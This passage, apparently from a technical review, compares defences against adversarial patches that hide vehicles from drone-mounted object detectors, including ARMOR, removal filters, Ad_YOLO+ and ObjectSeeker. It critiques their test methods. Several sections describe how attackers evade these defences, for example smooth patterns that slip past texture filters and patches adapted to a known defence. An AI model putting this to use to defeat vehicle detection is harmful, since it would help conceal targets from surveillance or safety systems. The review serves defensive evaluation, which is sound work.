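| Street, fixed camera | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.36 / 0.73 | 0.14 / 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.75 | |
| Car park, moving drone | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.71 |
| Street, much smaller detector (YOLOv11n) | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.68 | |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.59 | |

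On the street, patches of random noise lowered ARMOR's average score only from 0.92 to 0.87, so the computed patterns caused most of the remaining damage. But random noise is an easy control for ARMOR because the detector was trained on it. A plain sheet of the same size would have been a stricter control.

Wang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Random patches in training raised the average score against defence-aware patches from 0.14 to 0.25, and the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. The black backgrounds also caused so many false alarms that average precision under attack fell to 0.30. The third phase brought average precision back to 0.97.

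ARMOR's advantage looks much smaller when measured by average precision. Against defence-aware patches, the ordinarily fine-tuned detector still had an average precision of 0.95. The patches had pushed the cars' scores far below the usual threshold of 0.5, but almost everything else in the picture scored even lower. Someone watching this street could therefore have found nearly all the cars by lowering the threshold.

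Wang and colleagues attribute ARMOR's success to simpler internal features that concentrate on the cars, but their measurements provide little support for this. The features had an estimated 1.64 dimensions in ARMOR and 1.74 in the original detector, with standard deviations above 0.5. The original detector also hadn't been trained on images of the street, so any difference might come from ordinary fine-tuning.

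### From a fixed camera to a moving one

A fixed camera records the same road and buildings in training and in testing, so the detector can learn that nothing in this background is a car. A drone keeps flying over new backgrounds, where a lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms. The 63 test frames also directly follow the training frames in the same video, and probably show many of the same cars.

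The drone test is better evidence because its 541 images come from a moving drone over a crowded car park, with a changing background and some jitter. ARMOR's average score stayed at 0.71 even against the defence-aware patch. But the paper doesn't report average precision for this test, or the height, speed or exposure time. The patches were also digital, so the camera's blur didn't affect them as it did the cars.

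For the blur test, Wang and colleagues ran three palm-sized toy cars on pull-back motors and reused the detectors trained on the street. The printed patch lowered ARMOR's average score only from 0.65 to 0.59, while the ordinary detector's fell from 0.95 to 0.23. But the ordinary detector scored far higher on cars without patches, so ARMOR would have the higher average score in these conditions only if more than about 45 per cent of the cars carried patches.

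Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more on how the cars themselves look, which blur alters. That is plausible, but toys also look different from real cars, and without a test on stationary toys it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from blur. Blur from a car moving in front of a still camera also affects only the car, whereas a moving camera blurs the whole scene.

### Finding and removing the patch

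In a removal defence, a filter marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, software paints over or reconstructs them, and the detector then runs on the cleaned image. The filter may detect unusually strong texture, or it may be a network trained on example patches. The detector needs no retraining, which is useful when a team has bought it from someone else.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences on images of people. With no defence, average precision was 30.7 per cent across all attacks and detectors. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 per cent and took about 71 milliseconds per image. PAD, another filter, reached 76.1 per cent but took around 30 seconds per image. With printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them too.

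Patches are harder to find and remove when the target is small. Zheng and colleagues' filters located small patches less accurately than large ones. Painting over a patch can also hide much of a small car, leaving the detector little to recognise. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, therefore tried to restore the covered part of the vehicle.

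One defence uses a small network to remove patches from images. To train it, ordinary textures, such as stripes and weaves, were pasted onto vehicles in VisDrone's drone images, and the network learned to reproduce the original pictures. Its training included no adversarial patches. The network has about 1.2 million parameters, while the detectors it protects have 7 to 21 million.

They tested seven detectors, with patches covering 20 per cent of each vehicle's bounding box. They left out objects smaller than 0.1 per cent of the image, so in a 640-by-640 frame the smallest remaining box was about 20 pixels square and its patch about 9 pixels wide. The attack success rate is an average over score thresholds and four vehicle classes. For the grey and random patches, the rates with the filter are calculated from the relative improvements Pathak and colleagues report.

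| Patch | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 53% | about 46% |
| Random | 55% | about 43% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 59% |

Subtracting the grey patch's rate leaves a net attack success of 31 points without the filter and about 13 with it. The filter therefore removed more than half of the adversarial pattern's effect and a little of the effect of covering the vehicle. An adversarial patch with the filter still hid more vehicles than the plain grey patch did without it.

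Pathak and colleagues also photographed 1:50 toy vehicles from heights of 1 to 6 feet, equivalent to about 15 to 91 metres for full-size vehicles. They show one example in which the filter makes a hidden car detectable again, but they don't report a success rate or compare results between heights.

### Detecting the patch as an object

A detector can also learn to report patches directly. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) added "patch" to the classes of YOLOv2, so the detector could draw one box around the patch and another around the person carrying it. This method doesn't paint over any of the image, so it doesn't remove any part of the target.

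Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, extended this to robots that follow a vehicle. Their detector, Ad_YOLO+, is a large YOLOv5 trained on everyday photographs and on drone images with patches added. They call the patches "adaptive" because software resizes and moves them in every frame to cover 30 per cent of the target's box. The pattern does not change as the robot moves, and the attacker does not adapt it to the defence.

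In a simulator, average precision for the target was 71.4 per cent with Ad_YOLO+ and 8.8 per cent with a small, undefended YOLOv5. The change of detector may account for part of this gain, since Gu and colleagues also found that their patches transferred poorly between sizes of YOLOv5. The software pasted the patch onto each finished frame, centred on the car, so the patch never blurred or tilted as a real one would.

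The paper also reports a "provable" accuracy of up to 80.2 per cent for a stationary target, and 1.7 points less for a moving one. It defines this as the share of cases in which the answer is mathematically guaranteed. But it gives no such proof, and the percentages appear to come from running the detector on patched images. Accuracy fell sharply when the patch covered half the box. Ad_YOLO+ also failed to detect patches computed on other image collections, a serious weakness when the attacker chooses the images.

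### Patterns too smooth for a texture filter

Many filters assume that a patch has more fine texture than its surroundings. *IPG* describes this as typical of patches. It also states that patches usually lie away from the main objects in the picture, but a patch on a car roof does not.

The assumption about texture may also fail from a height. At 40 metres, a camera averages away most of a roof pattern's fine detail, and blur removes more. The broad patches of colour that survive may have edges no sharper than those of a windscreen or sunroof. A filter set to catch strong texture could then miss the pattern, while lowering its threshold would also make it mark ordinary parts of cars. This remains a hypothesis, because none of the defence tests described here measured how well a filter finds the same vehicle patch from several heights.

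Tests on patterns that attackers deliberately made smooth support this indirectly. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could easily get past one texture filter, LGS, by favouring smooth patterns when computing the attack. In the ARMOR tests, a defence based on JPEG compression worked well against random noise but barely helped against the smoother adversarial patches. PAD, which also looks for unusual image statistics, detected only one of two patches in a street example.

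Fine texture only partly explains which patches the filters catch. Zheng and colleagues found similar amounts of fine detail in patches that filters usually catch and in natural-looking ones that they usually miss. They concluded that the filters missed patches that looked unlike their training examples. Retraining three defences on a more varied collection improved average precision by a mean of 15.1 points.

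Their tests with printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres cannot settle the question for drones. The patches became less effective with distance, so the detectors found more people anyway. A person at 9 metres also fills far more of the picture than a car does from 40 metres.

### Certified limits on what a patch can do

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pattern, can hide a particular object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains such proofs by hiding parts of the image. For each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, the software blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides. It also runs the detector on the whole image. Most objects are then detected many times, so the software discards boxes that mostly repeat one from the whole image and merges the rest.

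To certify an object, the software checks every position the patch could take. At each one, it looks for a blacked-out image that hides the whole patch but still lets the detector find the object. The patch cannot affect that detection because none of its pixels are visible. The software also checks that false boxes elsewhere could not make it discard the correct one. If the object passes at every position, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

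The usual measure is certified recall, the share of all objects that pass certification. On one standard set of photographs, with a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, it was 58.9 per cent for patches far from the object, 46.7 per cent for patches near it and 18.0 per cent for patches on it. Any box of the right class that overlaps the object at all counts as a success.

These percentages do not apply to drone images. A square patch covering 1 per cent of the virtual camera's frame is 96 pixels wide, while a car seen from 40 metres is about 80 by 32 pixels. Such a patch could cover the whole car, and no defence can recover a car that is completely hidden. A more realistic roof patch, 1.2 metres wide, spans 21 pixels. Hiding it with a vertical line would leave the detector at most about 29 pixels of bonnet or boot from which to recognise the car. The share of cars that could pass is unknown,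 because Xiang and colleagues did not test aerial images.

The defence also needs 121 detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time per image to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other changes. The 10-watt computer in Ye and Kyrkou's tests ran one detector at 11.5 frames per second, so 121 runs would take over 10 seconds. *ARES* (2025) switches certified detection on only when needed, and reports up to 8.9 times the frame rate in experiments for road vehicles. The guarantee applies only while certified detection is on, so an attack that fails to trigger it would face an ordinary detector.

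### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong merely because the attacker didn't design the patch to defeat it. In a fair test, the attacker can compute a new patch with the defence in place. The table shows what the attacker knew in each test, how much the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and how much running time it added.

| Defence | Unaltered images, before and after | Running time | What the attacker knew |
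|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Average score 0.96, then 0.92 | Unchanged, because only training differs | Detector and defence |
| Pathak and colleagues' filter | Average precision 0.54–0.61 before, no number after | About 4% longer | Detector only |
| Ad_YOLO+ | Similar to a small YOLOv5 | 18 frames per second, like an undefended detector of its size | An undefended YOLOv5 |
| PAD, on the ARMOR street | Average score 0.96, then 0.94–0.96 | About 30 seconds per image in Zheng and colleagues' tests | Detector only |
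| ObjectSeeker | Average precision 94.3%, then 92.9% | 121 detector runs | Everything |

The ARMOR paper tests several versions of the defence-aware attack, changing one feature at a time. The average score ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 and was lowest when the search started from random colours instead of the transfer patch. An attacker would use the most effective version, so 0.48, which is just below the usual threshold, is a better summary than the 0.62 in the main results. Combining the changes might lower the score further.

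ARMOR still did better than its rivals, which scored between 0.14 and 0.30. The paper also calls the attacks on the rivals defence-aware, but it used a patch computed against the fine-tuned detector without the rivals' filters or other processing. The rivals therefore faced an attack that was easier to withstand than the one ARMOR faced, and an attacker who took their filters into account might have done more damage.

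Zheng and colleagues did adapt attacks to the filters, and many of the filters then became much less effective. PAD held up best, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complexity, because it is hard to work backwards through PAD from the detector's scores to the colours of the patch. This protection is weak, because a better search may succeed where the first one failed, as it did in Shrestha and colleagues' rendered tests. Pathak and colleagues' filter is a small network that software can work backwards through, so an attacker could also include it in the computation, but nobody has reported trying.

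### Whether training for bad weather also helps

Many teams already train on images with artificial snow, rain, fog and lighting changes, which takes little extra effort. Results from the ARMOR tests differ on whether this training also protects against adversarial patches.

| Street, ordinary fine-tuning | Without weather in training | With weather in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, transfer patch | 0.18 | 0.36 |
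| Average score, defence-aware patch | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Average precision, transfer patch | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Average precision, defence-aware patch | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues looked mainly at the detector's scores and concluded that weather training does not make it robust. That is right at a fixed threshold of 0.5. But average precision rose by a very large amount, which means that the cars stood out from the background again, although at low scores. Part of the gain may come from training on more examples, because the weather version used ten altered copies of every photograph. A version trained on ten unaltered copies of each would have been a useful control.

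ARMOR was also tested with weather and the attack combined. With random weather on the test images, its average score was 0.85 without a patch, 0.61 with the transfer patch and 0.54 with the defence-aware patch. The ordinary detector scored about 0.35 with either patch. The same software generated the weather for training and testing, so real fog or rain might have a different effect.

Chen and Chu weight each sensor according to the weather, but their simulation hardly tests this weighting, because the thickest cloud lowered the optical sensor's chance of detection by only one percentage point. They also have a person check possible targets, but only those whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. A patch that lowered a vehicle's probability below that threshold would therefore also prevent the person from checking it.

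Adding motion blur to training images might help in the same way as adding weather, particularly for ARMOR, which lost a lot of accuracy on the moving toys, but none of these studies trained a detector on blurred images and then attacked it with patches. They also don't report how well a defence protects real vehicles as the drone climbs, although height changes how large the car appears, how much detail is visible in the pattern and the number of pixels available to a filter.
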